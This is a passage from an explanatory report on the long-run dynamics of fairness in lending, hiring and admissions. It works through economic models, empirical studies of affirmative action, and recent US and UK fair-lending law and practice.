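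Acharya and colleagues assume that a group's average wealth in the next generation, on a scale from 0 to 1, equals the share of the group that the university admits. This gives

next w = Φ(K × (v × w − t)),

where w is the group's average wealth, v is the weight that the university puts on wealth, and t is its admission threshold. Φ turns the result into a share between 0 and 1 using the standard bell curve. K depends on how talent and wealth vary and on how well the score reflects what the university wants.

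If the university cares only about talent, v is zero and w disappears from the right-hand side, so both groups have the same average wealth after one generation. If v is positive but K × v is small enough, the gap closes more slowly. If K × v is large, there can be two stable levels of wealth, and a group that starts poor stays poor.

Suppose the score and the university's preferences both give equal weight to talent and wealth, each of which has a standard deviation of 0.2. With a threshold of 0.25, a group whose average wealth starts above 0.5 ends at 0.94, and one that starts below 0.5 ends at 0.06. The table shows how two possible reforms would change this:

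| Reform | Lower stable level | Higher stable level |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.96 |
| Threshold lowered to 0.20 | None | 0.98 |
| Test that measures only talent | 0.01 | 0.99 |

Admitting more people either raises both levels or removes the lower one. A test that measures only talent widens the gap in this example, even though talent is the same in both groups. The university still wants wealthy students, so if the test reveals nothing about an applicant's own wealth, the university relies more on the average wealth of the applicant's group. Acharya and colleagues prove that the two levels move closer together when the test's weights on talent and wealth are closer to the university's own.

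They also consider paying group B directly. In the example, a payment that raised B's average wealth above 0.5 would be enough, because B would then climb to the higher level without further help. They find that one large payment is often cheaper in the long run than a series of smaller ones, unless society puts little value on the future.

Acharya and colleagues suggest that ending preferences for the children of alumni and ignoring applicants' ability to pay could reduce inequality over time. But in their model, selecting for talent works only because the university takes group wealth into account and requires a higher score from the richer group. If it had to use one cut-off for everyone, the richer group's wealth would continue to raise its scores and its admission rate.

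### What a rule on decisions can reach

A constraint on decisions can act most directly on inherited advantage, because a college place changes what a family passes on. In Acharya and colleagues' model, demographic parity would equalise average wealth in one generation, because wealth depends only on the share admitted. This result favours demographic parity by assuming that everyone admitted benefits equally. In Heidari and Kleinberg's model, only students who succeed move up, and the families left in B keep their disadvantage.

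Lending and hiring decisions can also change who visibly succeeds, and so whom people copy, but the direction of the effect is hard to predict. In Raab and Liu's model, equal opportunity has no effect on a lender that already uses a single cut-off, and demographic parity can keep group B behind. Role models can help group B or discourage effort, depending on how strong the rule is. A constraint on hiring or lending does not affect segregated networks unless it also changes whom people live, study or work with. Changing those ties requires a policy that acts on people's starting conditions, before anyone assesses them.

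## Temporary interventions and whether their gains last

Many supporters of scholarships, quotas and loan guarantees hope to end them one day. Whether that is possible depends on how a group's qualification rate would change without them. If the rate has only one equilibrium, it returns there after any temporary measure, so the measure can at most speed up a change that was coming anyway. If there are two stable equilibria, a temporary measure can have a permanent effect, but only if it moves the rate into the better equilibrium's basin of attraction, the range from which the rate reaches that equilibrium without further help.

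In the first worked example, the tipping point was 50%. If a programme raises q_B from 30% to 55% and then stops, q_B keeps rising to 60%. If the programme raises it only to 45%, q_B falls to 40%, the level it would have reached without the programme.

A measure can fail because it ends too early. Suppose a regulator makes the lender accept everyone in B's middle band. Over four rounds, q_B rises to 39%, 45.3%, 49.7% and 52.8%. If the rule ends after three rounds, q_B falls back to 40%, but a fourth round makes the gain permanent. An evaluator who saw q_B rise by almost 20 points in three rounds might easily conclude that the rule had worked.

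A measure can also be too weak, however long it lasts. If the regulator required the lender to accept only a third of B's middle band, q_B would never exceed 46.7%, and the rule would have to stay in place permanently to preserve even that gain. A mandate also cannot end without loss if equal treatment depends on it, as in the patronising equilibrium that Coate and Loury describe.

*An Economic Argument for Affirmative Action* (Foster and Vohra, 1992) bases its case for intervention on a market with two equilibria, only one of which is discriminatory. Employers choose whom to hire, and two classes of workers, alike except for their labels, choose whether to train. The discriminatory equilibrium is Pareto inferior, meaning that some people are worse off in it and nobody is better off. Moving the market to the other equilibrium would therefore leave no one worse off in the end, and no one would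 have a reason to move it back. This doesn't hold in Moro and Norman's model, where group A's skilled workers earn more when group B is behind and so would lose from equality.

### A parity rule for first jobs

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, work out how a temporary rule could make two groups equal. In their model, workers first apply to a temporary market, where employers must hire the same share of each group. Workers hired there later move to a permanent market, which has no such rule. Anyone who fails to enter the temporary market never gets another chance at skilled work, so the rule applies where exclusion does the most damage.

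Ability has the same distribution in both groups, but group B has a worse reputation, meaning that a smaller share of all its members has recently produced good results at work. A better reputation makes education cheaper for a group's next members, much as skilled contacts do in the model by Bowles, Loury and Sethi. Workers who invest more in education are more likely to be qualified. Under a single cut-off, B's higher education costs keep out able people while less able people from A get in. The parity rule makes employers set a lower cut-off for B, so they hire equally able people from both groups.

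At first, a smaller share of B's hires are qualified, because they have invested less. But results also depend on effort. Suppose that workers who try hard produce good results 90% of the time. Those who don't try hard do so 50% of the time if they are qualified and 30% if they are not. Effort is easier for qualified workers, so 80% of them try hard, compared with 50% of unqualified workers. Qualified workers then produce good results 82% of the time and unqualified workers 60%. If 70% of A's hires and 40% of B's are qualified, the 30-point gap in qualifications leads to only a 6.6-point gap in results.

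B's reputation therefore improves relative to A's. Education becomes cheaper for B's next generation, more of them qualify, and the gap shrinks again. Employers hire a fixed share of each group, so B's cut-off rises as its applicants improve. In the patronising equilibrium, by contrast, employers promote more and more people who failed the test. Once the cut-offs are equal, the rule no longer affects anyone's decisions.

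In the permanent market, employers look only at each worker's record. They hire workers whose share of good results is close to what steady effort would produce, and they allow less for bad luck as the record gets longer. Workers therefore have the same reason to try hard as they did in their first job.

Hu and Chen prove that the groups converge from any starting reputations while the rule is in force. The proof requires the gap in results to be smaller than the gap in qualifications, as in the example, and the gap in the next generation's qualifications to be no larger than the gap in results. They assume the second condition, because they don't derive any limit on how strongly education responds to reputation. If each point of difference in results led to five points of difference in qualifications, the 6.6-point gap in results would become a 33-point gap in qualifications, wider than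 the original 30.

Equality is also less certain to last after the rule ends. Groups with equal reputations would get equal shares of the jobs without any rule. But Hu and Chen show that gaps need not shrink when employers ignore group membership, so a gap that reappeared by chance might grow. Their theorem does not establish how large a gap the market could correct by itself.

They also prove that the rule can leave some people in B better off and nobody worse off, compared with hiring that ignores group membership. This holds if employers want more skilled workers than they can find and extra skilled workers don't lower wages. The people from A who lose their places would not have met the permanent market's standard, but the comparison leaves out what they would have earned in the temporary market.

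### A bank that never learns

A temporary measure can also work by changing what the decision-maker knows. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models competition between a mainstream bank with low interest rates and a subprime bank that charges more. The two groups are equally creditworthy on average, and both banks know it. But the banks have fewer complete credit records for group B, so they overestimate how much the returns on loans to that group vary.

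Each bank must keep the chance of losing more than a set amount below some level, typically 1% or 5%. This limit, known as Value-at-Risk, takes priority over profit, so a bank may refuse loans it expects to make money on.

Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn 5 on its loans to B and can accept at most a 5% chance of losing more than 10. If returns follow a bell curve, the worst 5% of outcomes begin 1.645 standard deviations below the average. The true standard deviation is 8, so they begin at a loss of 8.2, which is within the limit. But the bank believes the standard deviation is 12, so it calculates a loss of 14.7 and refuses to lend. The subprime bank also believes the standard deviation is 12, but it charges enough to expect a profit of 10. It therefore calculates a loss of 9.7 and lends.

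The mainstream bank would correct its estimate if it saw how B's borrowers repaid. Because it never lends to them, the estimate stays at 12, and the subprime bank can charge B's members the highest rate they will accept. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this situation, which they call the subprime trap, can continue indefinitely.

Their remedy is a subsidy just large enough to bring the mainstream bank within its risk limit. In the example, the subsidy starts at 4.7. Once the bank has seen enough repayments to lower its estimate of the standard deviation to 10, it needs only about 1.5, and below an estimate of about 9.1 it needs nothing. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that the subsidy always ends after a finite time, and that competition then removes the subprime bank's extra charge. The theorem sets no limit on how long this takes or what it costs. It also requires that lending to B really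 is safe enough to meet the bank's risk limit without a subsidy. If the true standard deviation were 10, the bank would need a subsidy of about 1.5 forever.

A bank might also lend only to members of B with complete credit files. It would then learn nothing about those with incomplete files, who would stay in the trap, so the subsidy has to reach them too.

To motivate the model, Bouyamourn and Tolbert looked at 431,551 American mortgage applications from 2024, all from single applicants listed as Black or white. The last two rows show how far approved borrowers' interest rates were above the best rate available to prime borrowers, in percentage points.

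| | Black applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Income missing from the application | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| Denied, complete data | 26.1% | 9.8% |
| Denied, income missing | 57.6% | 23.1% |
| Extra interest, complete data | 0.85 | 0.62 |
| Extra interest, income missing | 1.12 | 0.74 |

These figures are only loosely consistent with the model. Missing income is associated with a larger percentage-point rise in denials for Black applicants, but the denial rate slightly more than doubles in both groups. Few applicants lack an income figure, so they account for only about half a point of the overall gap of roughly 17 points in denial rates. Thin credit histories could matter more, but the table doesn't measure them, and it doesn't adjust for credit scores.

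In the model, each group's creditworthiness is fixed, so the subsidy cannot change q_A or q_B. B stays in the trap because the mainstream bank has a mistaken belief about risk. Correcting that belief gives B access to cheaper loans, but this would affect qualifications only if borrowing changes them, as the earlier lending models assume.

### Employers whose knowledge goes out of date

The mainstream bank keeps what it has learned about B. Baek and Makhdoumi's *The Feedback Loop of Statistical Discrimination* assumes instead that such knowledge fades. In their model, a firm judges applicants from a group more accurately if it hired more people from that group in the previous round. Older information matters less because jobs change and employees leave.

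The firm hires everyone whose expected skill is above a fixed level. When it judges a group's applicants inaccurately, it treats most of them as close to the group's average, as in Phelps's model, and few seem good enough. It then hires fewer people from the group and judges the next applicants even less accurately.

In an invented example, skill follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the firm hires applicants with an expected skill of at least 1. The variance of the error in its assessments is 8 divided by the number of people it hired from the group in the previous round. If 100 people from the group apply each round, the tipping point is about 3.5 hires. Hiring settles at about 7.6 people per round if it starts above that point and falls to zero if it starts below.

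Suppose a rule makes the firm hire three people from the group in each of ten rounds, thirty in all. The firm is still below the tipping point when the rule ends, and it gradually stops hiring from the group. If it instead has to hire ten people in a single round, it chooses to hire nine in the next, and hiring settles at 7.6 a round. The firm would learn more from the thirty hires than from the ten if its knowledge never went out of date.

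Baek and Makhdoumi prove that small groups are at a disadvantage even when their members are equally skilled. If 200 people applied each round in the example, the firm would need to hire only 0.9% of them to pass the tipping point, instead of 3.5%, and its hiring rate would settle at 12.5% instead of 7.6%. With only 80 applicants, no hiring rate above zero would last.

In this model, temporarily requiring equal hiring rates is enough to produce lasting gains, provided the firm would sustain the shared rate for a group it judges well. If group B still falls back after the requirement ends, no better state exists for it, and more accurate assessment can't produce lasting gains either. But when groups compete for few places, the smaller group can lose all of them even if hiring rates start out equal.

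Skills are fixed in the main version of the model, but the two outcomes remain when applicants can improve their skills through effort. Both outcomes also appeared when Baek and Makhdoumi simulated a firm that used machine learning to predict skill from past hires.

In 2023, the US Supreme Court ended racial preferences in college admissions, and early data showed lower Black enrolment at three-quarters of colleges. Baek and Makhdoumi suggest that decades of affirmative action may never have reached a self-sustaining state, though they acknowledge that this is a simplification. The decline is weak evidence for their mechanism, because enrolment could also fall if colleges judged every applicant accurately but the groups were still unequally prepared.

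### American employers after affirmative action

Federal contractors in the United States provide a better test, because many came under an affirmative action rule and later left it. Under Executive Order 11246, issued in 1965, contractors with at least 50 employees and a contract worth $50,000 or more had to make a good-faith effort to employ minorities in proportion to their share of the qualified local workforce.

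In *The Persistent Effect of Temporary Affirmative Action*, Miller (2017) used employers' reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as they gained and lost contractor status. The main sample contains 36,030 workplaces that became contractors during this period, later stopped, and had no further contract in the data. Miller compared the change in the Black share of their employees with the trend at workplaces that never had a contract.

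Before the first contract, the trends did not differ. In the five years after it, the Black share rose by about 0.8 percentage points, from an average of 13.5%. It rose by about another 0.8 points in the five years after the last contract, and the effect was still visible more than a decade later. These changes are modest for one workplace, but Miller calculates that a rise of 0.8 to 1.3 points across the whole US workforce would have eliminated the gap in joblessness between Black and white people.

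Black workers' share of staff could have kept rising without further changes in how employers hired. If Black workers make up 14% of a workplace's staff but a steady 16% of its new hires, and the workplace replaces a tenth of its staff each year, their share grows by 0.8 percentage points in the first five years and another 0.5 in the next five. Miller had no data on individual hires and so could not test this directly.

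Miller found little sign that the Black share kept rising because employers hoped to win another contract. Workplaces with a larger Black share were no more likely to become contractors. Among former contractors that had gone four years without a contract, only about 8% had one the following year, yet the Black share was still rising. It also rose at about the same pace whether or not the workplace eventually won another contract.

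Miller concludes that the change was in employers rather than workers. One firm's contract barely affects whether training is worthwhile for people who look for jobs across a whole city. The results therefore provide no evidence that q_B rose. They are more consistent with models in which employers improve at judging a group than with models in which the group responds by training more.

The proposed explanation is that the rule led employers to invest in better ways of finding and assessing applicants, such as trained recruiters, job tests and links with schools. These are most useful for groups whose applicants an employer has trouble assessing accurately, and an employer that has paid for them has little reason to abandon them. Survey research by Holzer and Neumark found that regulated employers used more screening methods.

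Miller adds indirect evidence from workplace size, since larger employers tend to screen more thoroughly. The Black share of employees rises with workplace size under white hiring managers and falls under Black ones. This fits the idea that managers are better at judging applicants from their own group and that formal screening reduces the difference. But fewer than 200 of the workplaces had a Black hiring manager, and Miller does not treat the pattern as proof of causation. Other explanations are possible, such as Black employees recommending people they know or employers giving up a stereotype.

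Studies of similar policies have found less persistence. Earlier work by Miller and Carmit Segal found that when courts ended racial hiring quotas in American police departments, the Black share of officers stopped growing but did not fall. Fidan Ana Kurtulus, using some of the same data on contractors, estimated an initial gain of less than 0.1 points that disappeared within about four years. Miller argues that such comparisons understate the effect because they count former contractors as unregulated, even though the rule still influences whom they employ.

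Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor (2022), in *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?*, combined records of contracts and enforcement with data linking employers to their workers, and found the same rule ineffective in the 21st century. Their paper was an unfinished draft, but the lasting effect may have been specific to the decades Miller studied.

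## Policies designed to reach equality, and what they must know

In the first worked example, a temporary programme could have a permanent effect because the lender relaxed its cut-off once q_B reached 50%. If the lender had committed to one cut-off forever, there would have been a single equilibrium and no tipping point. Rateike, Valera and Forré (2024) use this property in *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*. They look for one fixed policy that leads both groups to a fair state from any starting point, and accept that decisions may be unfair along the way.

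### A fixed policy with a fair end state

In their lending model, each person has a credit score. The bank's chance of lending at each score, the chance of repayment and the chances of moving to another score afterwards all stay fixed over time, though they may differ between groups. Together they determine how likely a person at one score is to be at any other score in the next round. Such a process, in which the next state depends only on the present one, is called a Markov chain. A distribution of scores that stays the same from round to round is called a stationary distribution, and it serves as the model's equilibrium.

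In an invented example, borrowers have one of two scores, low or high. High scorers always get loans, and 10% of them fall to the low score each round. A low scorer who gets a loan has a 40% chance of rising in group A and a 20% chance in group B. Low scorers who are refused stay low. In the stationary distribution, as many people rise as fall.

| Low scorers who get loans | High scorers in A eventually | High scorers in B eventually |
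|---|---|---|
| All of both groups | 80% | 67% |
| Half of both groups | 67% | 50% |
| Half of A, all of B | 67% | 67% |

If people with the same score are equally likely to repay in both groups, the last policy achieves social equality, and any initial gap shrinks by 30% each round. If it replaces lending to half of each group, it raises B by 17 points and leaves A unchanged, but if it replaces lending to everyone, it lowers A and leaves B unchanged.

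Rateike and colleagues make sure that a policy converges by imposing two conditions on each group's Markov chain. The chain must be irreducible, meaning that people at any score can eventually reach any other. If the lender refused all low scorers and high scorers never fell, everyone would keep their starting score and the gap between groups would last forever. The chain must also be aperiodic, meaning that people don't move through the scores in a fixed cycle. If all high scorers became low scorers each round and all low scorers became high scorers, the share of high scorers in a group that started at 60% would alternate between 60% and 40%.

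Under these conditions, a one-off subsidy can't change where a group ends up. If a grant lifted half of B's low scorers to the high score, B would reach 67% sooner under the last policy in the table, but would go no higher. Training that permanently doubled B's chance of rising would take it to 80%. Rateike and colleagues still see a use for one-off subsidies, which can make the early rounds fairer while the policy gradually takes effect.

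A computer searches for a policy whose stationary distribution meets the chosen goal. If no such policy exists, changing the policy from round to round won't help, because any policy that settled at the goal would itself have been a solution. In Zhang and colleagues' model, for example, no policy can equalise qualification rates when the groups' possible rates don't overlap. The goal can be equal qualification rates, but in their main tests Rateike and colleagues sought the highest profit at which acceptance rates among people who would repay differed between groups by at most one percentage point. Groups can meet that goal with quite different qualification rates.

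For the first tests, they sorted the 2003 credit scores into four levels. They assumed that repayment usually raises a score and that a default leaves it unchanged, a much milder assumption than Liu and colleagues' 150-point penalty. Over 200 rounds, the fixed policy led every starting population they tried to the same fair distribution. It earned only slightly less than a policy retrained each round to maximise profit. A policy retrained each round to satisfy equal opportunity also became fair, but by lending to everybody.

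A shock to people's scores in the third round changed the results along the way but not the long-run outcome. In another run, refused applicants got advice from the third round onwards on how to improve their chances. This did change the long-run outcome, raising the share of likely repayers who got loans from about 81% to about 94%.

All of these tests treated the chances of moving between scores as known. Rateike and colleagues then used the COMPAS reoffending records to simulate a history of decisions from which a policymaker would have to estimate those chances. The final gap in equal opportunity was 0.9 percentage points with the true chances, 7.0 points with estimates from the simulated history, and 8.0 points when the chances were learned from scratch during deployment. Starting from the historical estimates and updating them for ten rounds reduced the gap to 1.0 point.

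That last result is encouraging, but ten rounds can take a long time. Rateike and colleagues point out that reoffending data usually cover two years, degrees take three to six, and some loans run for thirty. They use this to argue for fixing a policy in advance rather than continually adjusting it, but it is also a reason to doubt that the chances of moving between scores would stay the same until the groups reached equality.

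### Equal gains and equal levels

Lear and Zhang (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies*, use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves its decisions by trial and error. Their fairness goal is qualification gain parity. A gain function gives a number to every move from one level of qualification to another, and a person's total gain is the sum over all rounds. The policy satisfies parity if

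average expected gain in A − average expected gain in B = 0.

Equal gains leave an initial gap unchanged. If group A's average score starts at 6 and group B's at 4, and both rise by one point, the groups are still two points apart. Lear and Zhang therefore add a version that counts the starting gap as a gain A made in an imaginary earlier round, so B has to gain two points more than A.

The choice of gain function matters nearly as much. In their experiments, Lear and Zhang measure gain as the difference between the cubes of the new and old scores, because they assume that progress is harder near the top. A rise from 5 to 6 counts as 91 units before scaling (216 − 125), while a rise from 2 to 3 counts as 19. A borrower who starts at 2 must reach about 4.6 to match the gain of one who rises from 5 to 6, which narrows the gap between them from 3 points to 1.4. With plain scores, equal gains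 would have left the gap at 3.

The program simulates many loans and shifts its policy towards decisions that turned out well. Its objective rewards profit and subtracts a penalty proportional to the squared gap in gains. Another penalty discourages sudden policy changes.

Lear and Zhang tested this in the simulated lending environment that Srinivasan and colleagues used, with repayment chances estimated from two sets of consumer loan data. They let scores drift up or down independently of any loan. In one of the three settings, the groups started with the same scores, but group B's tended to drift down more and up less, so a lender would have to counteract the drift to keep them equal. In all three settings, the method left a smaller gap in gains than a profit-maximising policy and two earlier fairness methods, and its profit was fairly competitive. When Lear and Zhang also counted the starting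 gap, the groups' score distributions ended up closer together than under the other methods, though not identical.

They also split the gap in gains by cause. One part comes directly from the loans. Another comes later, because loans move people into positions from which they gain more or less. The rest would arise even if the lender refused everybody. Training reduced the direct part more than the delayed part.

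Another version of the program adds benefit fairness, the rule that people who would gain equally from a loan should be equally likely to get one. This rule can conflict with equal gains between groups. Suppose a loan would raise scores by two points on average for 60% of A and 30% of B, and do nothing for everyone else. A lender that lends to everyone who would benefit and no one else satisfies benefit fairness, but A gains 1.2 points per member while B gains 0.6. In the simulations, adding the rule usually reduced profit. It also reduced the gap in gains further in one of the three settings and made little difference to it in the other two.

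### Records that hide the gap

Both approaches need to know how qualified people are, and a lender usually finds out only for those it accepts. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants from each group and makes these decisions:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 500 | 125 |
| Accepted who repay | 400 (80%) | 100 (80%) |
| Refused who would have repaid | 200 of 500 | 200 of 875 |
| Qualification rate | 60% | 30% |
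| Qualified people accepted | 67% | 33% |

In the lender's records, the two groups repay at the same rate, although their qualification rates are thirty points apart. The records leave out the applicants the lender refused, most of whom would have defaulted and far more of whom are in B. The records are even less useful for checking equal opportunity. As *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* points out, everyone recorded as repaying was accepted, so the measured gap between the groups is always zero.

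The paper proposes a learning method called SELLF, which predicts whether refused applicants would have repaid. The bias in a group's estimated qualification rate is its refusal rate times the average prediction error. To keep the true gap within five points, it is enough for the lender to keep the estimated gap within 2.5 points and the sum of the two groups' biases within 2.5 points. With the table's refusal rates of 50% and 87.5%, this allows an average error of up to about 1.8 points in each group. The lender can meet this standard by predicting better or refusing fewer people.

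SELLF estimates errors among refused applicants, whose outcomes are not observed, by giving extra weight to borrowers who resemble them. If the lender accepts one in ten applicants of a certain kind, each accepted applicant stands in for nine who were refused. This works only if every kind of applicant has had some chance of acceptance. SELLF therefore discourages policies that make accepted and refused applicants too different. In practice, this means the lender accepts some riskier applicants to learn about them.

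The table compares SELLF with three other automated decision-makers. Each started with 1,000 units of money. The lending test used simulated credit scores, and the goal was equal opportunity. The school test used data from a Brazilian national exam to decide who got a place on a preparatory course, and the goal was equal qualification rates.

| Method | Lending: gap (points) | Lending: final money | School: gap (points) | School: final money |
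|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 38 | 1,625 | 15 | 1,220 |
| Fairness penalty, accepted people's outcomes | 37 | 1,627 | 14 | 1,203 |
| Fairness penalty, everyone's true outcomes | 5 | 1,157 | 12 | 1,069 |
| SELLF | 3 | 1,246 | 12 | 1,132 |

In lending, a fairness penalty based on accepted applicants had almost no effect, while SELLF did at least as well as a method that had access to everyone's true outcome. But SELLF earned the lender 246 units of profit, about 60% less than the 625 earned by the profit-seeking policy.

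The school test is more relevant to social equality, and its result is less hopeful. Not even the method with perfect information reached the target of five points, so a school can measure the gap between groups accurately and still be unable to close it. In this simulation, students are more likely to pass next time if the course accepts them or if they have just passed, and less likely as they get older. Every method raised B's qualification rate, SELLF by the most, but the starting gap and the assumed dynamics mattered more than the admissions policy.

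The methods trained for 500,000 simulated steps, and the paper acknowledges that training on real people may be infeasible when the stakes are high. A cautious version of SELLF rejected every applicant whose chance of acceptance would otherwise have been below 25%. It held the gap at five points in lending but left a gap of 14 points in the school test.

### Changing what a late payment costs

If decisions have limited reach, a policymaker can try to change what follows from them. Aurora Zhang and Anette Hosoi (2024), in *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality*, model mortgage borrowers whose chance of paying on time rises by k after a timely payment and falls by c × k after a late one. For a borrower with chance p, the average change is

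k × p − c × k × (1 − p),

which is positive only if p is above c/(1 + c). When a late payment does twice as much damage as a timely one does good, c is 2 and the line is at two-thirds, as in Liu and colleagues' simulation. Refused applicants stay as they are. The lender has to use one cut-off for everyone, which Zhang and Hosoi adopt because US law forbids separate ones.

Zhang and Hosoi assume that at least as large a share of A as of B lies above any given chance of repaying. Then A's average rises at least as much as B's under a shared cut-off, as long as nobody reaches 0% or 100%. They state this for every shared cut-off, but it can fail when the cut-off is below c/(1 + c). Suppose c is 2, k is five points, everyone in A has a 20% chance of repaying and everyone in B has 5%. With a cut-off of 10%, only A's members get loans, and they lose seven points on average, which narrows the gap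 from 15 points to 8.

The exception supports the broader argument, because the cut-off that raises A's average most, two-thirds in this case, also raises B's most. Once the lender uses it, no constraint on its decisions can raise B's average further in that round, and the gap can narrow only if A's average ends up lower than it could have been.

This holds only for a lender that has already chosen the cut-off that is best for borrowers. A profit-seeking lender may break even only once p reaches 80%. Lending to members of B whose p is between two-thirds and 80% would then raise B's average without changing A's, but the lender would lose money on those loans and would need a separate cut-off for B.

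In the model, if the cut-off stays fixed and no one gets outside help, each group splits in two over many rounds. Some people become certain to pay on time. The others start below the cut-off or fall below it, and they get no further loans. The remaining gap between the groups depends largely on how many people in each are stuck below the cut-off.

Reducing c helps people before they get stuck. With c at 2 and k at five points, a borrower with a 60% chance of paying on time loses one point on average from a loan. With c at 1, the same borrower gains one point. Zhang and Hosoi suggest smaller drops in credit scores after a single late payment, and easier access to programmes that let borrowers postpone payments in a crisis. Their model assumes that a smaller penalty doesn't change a person's current chance of paying late, so it leaves out anyone who would pay late more often as a result.

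One study used simulations to compare three options: changing only the cut-offs, reducing the penalty for everyone, or reducing it twice as much for group B alone. Surprisingly, policymakers who cared more about overall outcomes than about equality often did best with the option that helped only B. Policymakers who care mainly about equality can reach it by using the cut-offs to hold group A back, but improving overall outcomes requires improving somebody's position, and B often has more to gain.

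For a more realistic starting point, Zhang and Hosoi estimated the risk of late payment among Black and white mortgage applicants in Massachusetts in 2021. White applicants had lower estimated risk across the whole range. When a late payment did less damage than a timely one did good, both groups rose to 100% without intervention. When a late payment did more damage and the policymaker could reduce that damage substantially, reducing it for everyone worked best. The exercise illustrates the mechanism better than it predicts outcomes in Massachusetts, because the risk estimates used only four characteristics of each loan and the simulation made everyone reapply each round.

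### What lenders and employers may do

Lending to half of A's low scorers and all of B's would be illegal for most American lenders. The Fair Housing Act of 1968 and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbid disparate treatment, which includes basing a loan decision on race or sex. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, explain that these laws also prohibit disparate impact, in which a neutral rule disadvantages a group and the lender can't justify the rule by a business need.

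The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) now rejects that reading of the 1974 Act. On April 22, 2026, it issued a final rule amending Regulation B, which implements the Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removes the "effects test" and states that there is no disparate-impact liability under the Act. The bureau received roughly 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed, effective July 21, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*.

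A regulator's reading does not bind the courts. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found that the Act covers disparate impact. According to another law firm's summary, Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, it is unclear whether courts will accept the new interpretation. Mortgage lenders can also be liable under the Fair Housing Act, and a change to Regulation B does not remove that liability.

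The rule also restricts special purpose credit programmes, which came closest to a legal version of separate cut-offs. The 1974 Act lets lenders set up these programmes for disadvantaged groups, but the new rule bars lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to define who qualifies. The National Consumer Law Center, which opposes the change, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* that this practically eliminates the programmes at for-profit lenders. Place (2026) reports in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban* that federal regulators issued guidance forbidding the programmes in August 2026, though some banks had already closed theirs.

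On October 29, the National Urban League and an association of community developers in Massachusetts sued to overturn the changes, according to an announcement from the center representing them (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

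The Civil Rights Act of 1991 also forbids employers to adjust test scores or use different test cut-offs by race or sex. It wrote disparate-impact liability into the employment discrimination statute, so an agency can't abolish that liability by changing a regulation. But President Trump ended the affirmative action rule for federal contractors that Miller studied when he revoked Executive Order 11246 in January 2025.

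British law also rules out a lower pass mark for B. Under the Equality Act 2010, an employer may favour a candidate from an under-represented group only over someone about equally qualified, and not as a blanket policy. However, the Act allows proportionate measures, such as training, to help a group overcome a disadvantage. In the models' terms, a British employer therefore has more freedom to raise B's transition rates than to lower B's cut-off. The Act also prohibits neutral rules that disadvantage a group unless they can be justified, in lending as well as in hiring.

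### How fair-lending programmes work in practice

Black and colleagues interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how American lenders test for discrimination. Every interviewee at a regulated lender described a dedicated fair-lending team. None of the procedures they describe resembles maximising profit subject to exact parity.

In a typical review, the team first removes protected characteristics and obvious stand-ins for them from the model's inputs. For the riskiest models, it then compares outcomes between groups, often by dividing one group's approval rate by the other's. If a lender approves 40% of group B and 50% of group A, the ratio is 0.8. Outside mortgage lending, banks rarely have data on race, so many estimate it from surnames and addresses.

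When the ratio is poor, lenders usually look for a less discriminatory model rather than change the cut-off for B. Most interviewees described removing one input at a time and retraining the model. A few lenders build thousands of alternatives and pick the fairest whose performance is within 1–2% of the best, while others accept no loss of performance. In the first worked example, equal opportunity cost the lender 12% of its profit and demographic parity cost it 24%. Profit and predictive performance are different measures, but few of these lenders would seriously consider losses of that size.

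The business side makes the final decision and can reject a fairer model and accept the legal risk. At one institution, the team compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates and considered the risk low if the model did not make the historical disparity worse. Under a test like this, a team can cite an existing gap between q_A and q_B as a reason not to change the model.

Lenders also keep information about race from the people who build their models, for fear of disparate treatment. Some engineers learned only that their model had failed and had to guess how to fix it. One lender gave its modellers an automatic estimate of bias but limited how often they could use it, so that they couldn't work out the underlying data from repeated attempts. Such restrictions would make it hard to develop the policies proposed by Rateike and colleagues or by Lear and Zhang, which depend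 on information about how each group responds to decisions.

Interviewees said regular inspections by regulators motivated this work far more than the threat of lawsuits, and several doubted the work would happen without legal pressure. Even before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB had announced it would no longer pursue bias assessments based solely on statistical evidence. Black and colleagues finished their interviews before the rule changed, so lenders may now be doing less than the interviewees described.

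## Field evidence on how people respond to easier or harder access

In 2004, as part of an experiment by Karlan and Zinman, a South African lender agreed to reconsider a random selection of applicants it would normally have refused. The researchers followed the applicants for up to 27 months (*Expanding Credit Access*, 2008).

### Applicants a lender nearly accepted

The lender made small loans to low-income workers, typically $127 over four months at 200% a year. About 3,000 new customers applied at eight branches in two months. Loan officers approved 1,405 of them and sorted the rest into 705 clearly bad risks and 787 borderline cases. The officers then received instructions to approve 325 of the borderline applicants, whom a computer had picked at random with better odds for those with better credit scores.

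The officers followed only 53% of these instructions, because their pay gave them a reason to avoid risk. Karlan and Zinman therefore compare everyone who got a second look with everyone who did not. They estimate that the effect of actually getting a loan is roughly twice as large as the figures in the table. The first four rows come from a survey of 626 applicants' households six to twelve months later, and the rest from credit records.

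| Outcome | Effect of a second look |
|---|---|
| Applicant has a job | +11 percentage points |
| Applicant has left a job since applying | −2.8 points |
| Household is above the poverty line | +7.4 points |
| Someone in the household went hungry in the past month | −5.8 points |
| Applicant has a credit score after one year | +7.6 points |
| Applicant has a credit score after two years | +6.7 points |
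| Level of the score, among people who have one | No detectable change |

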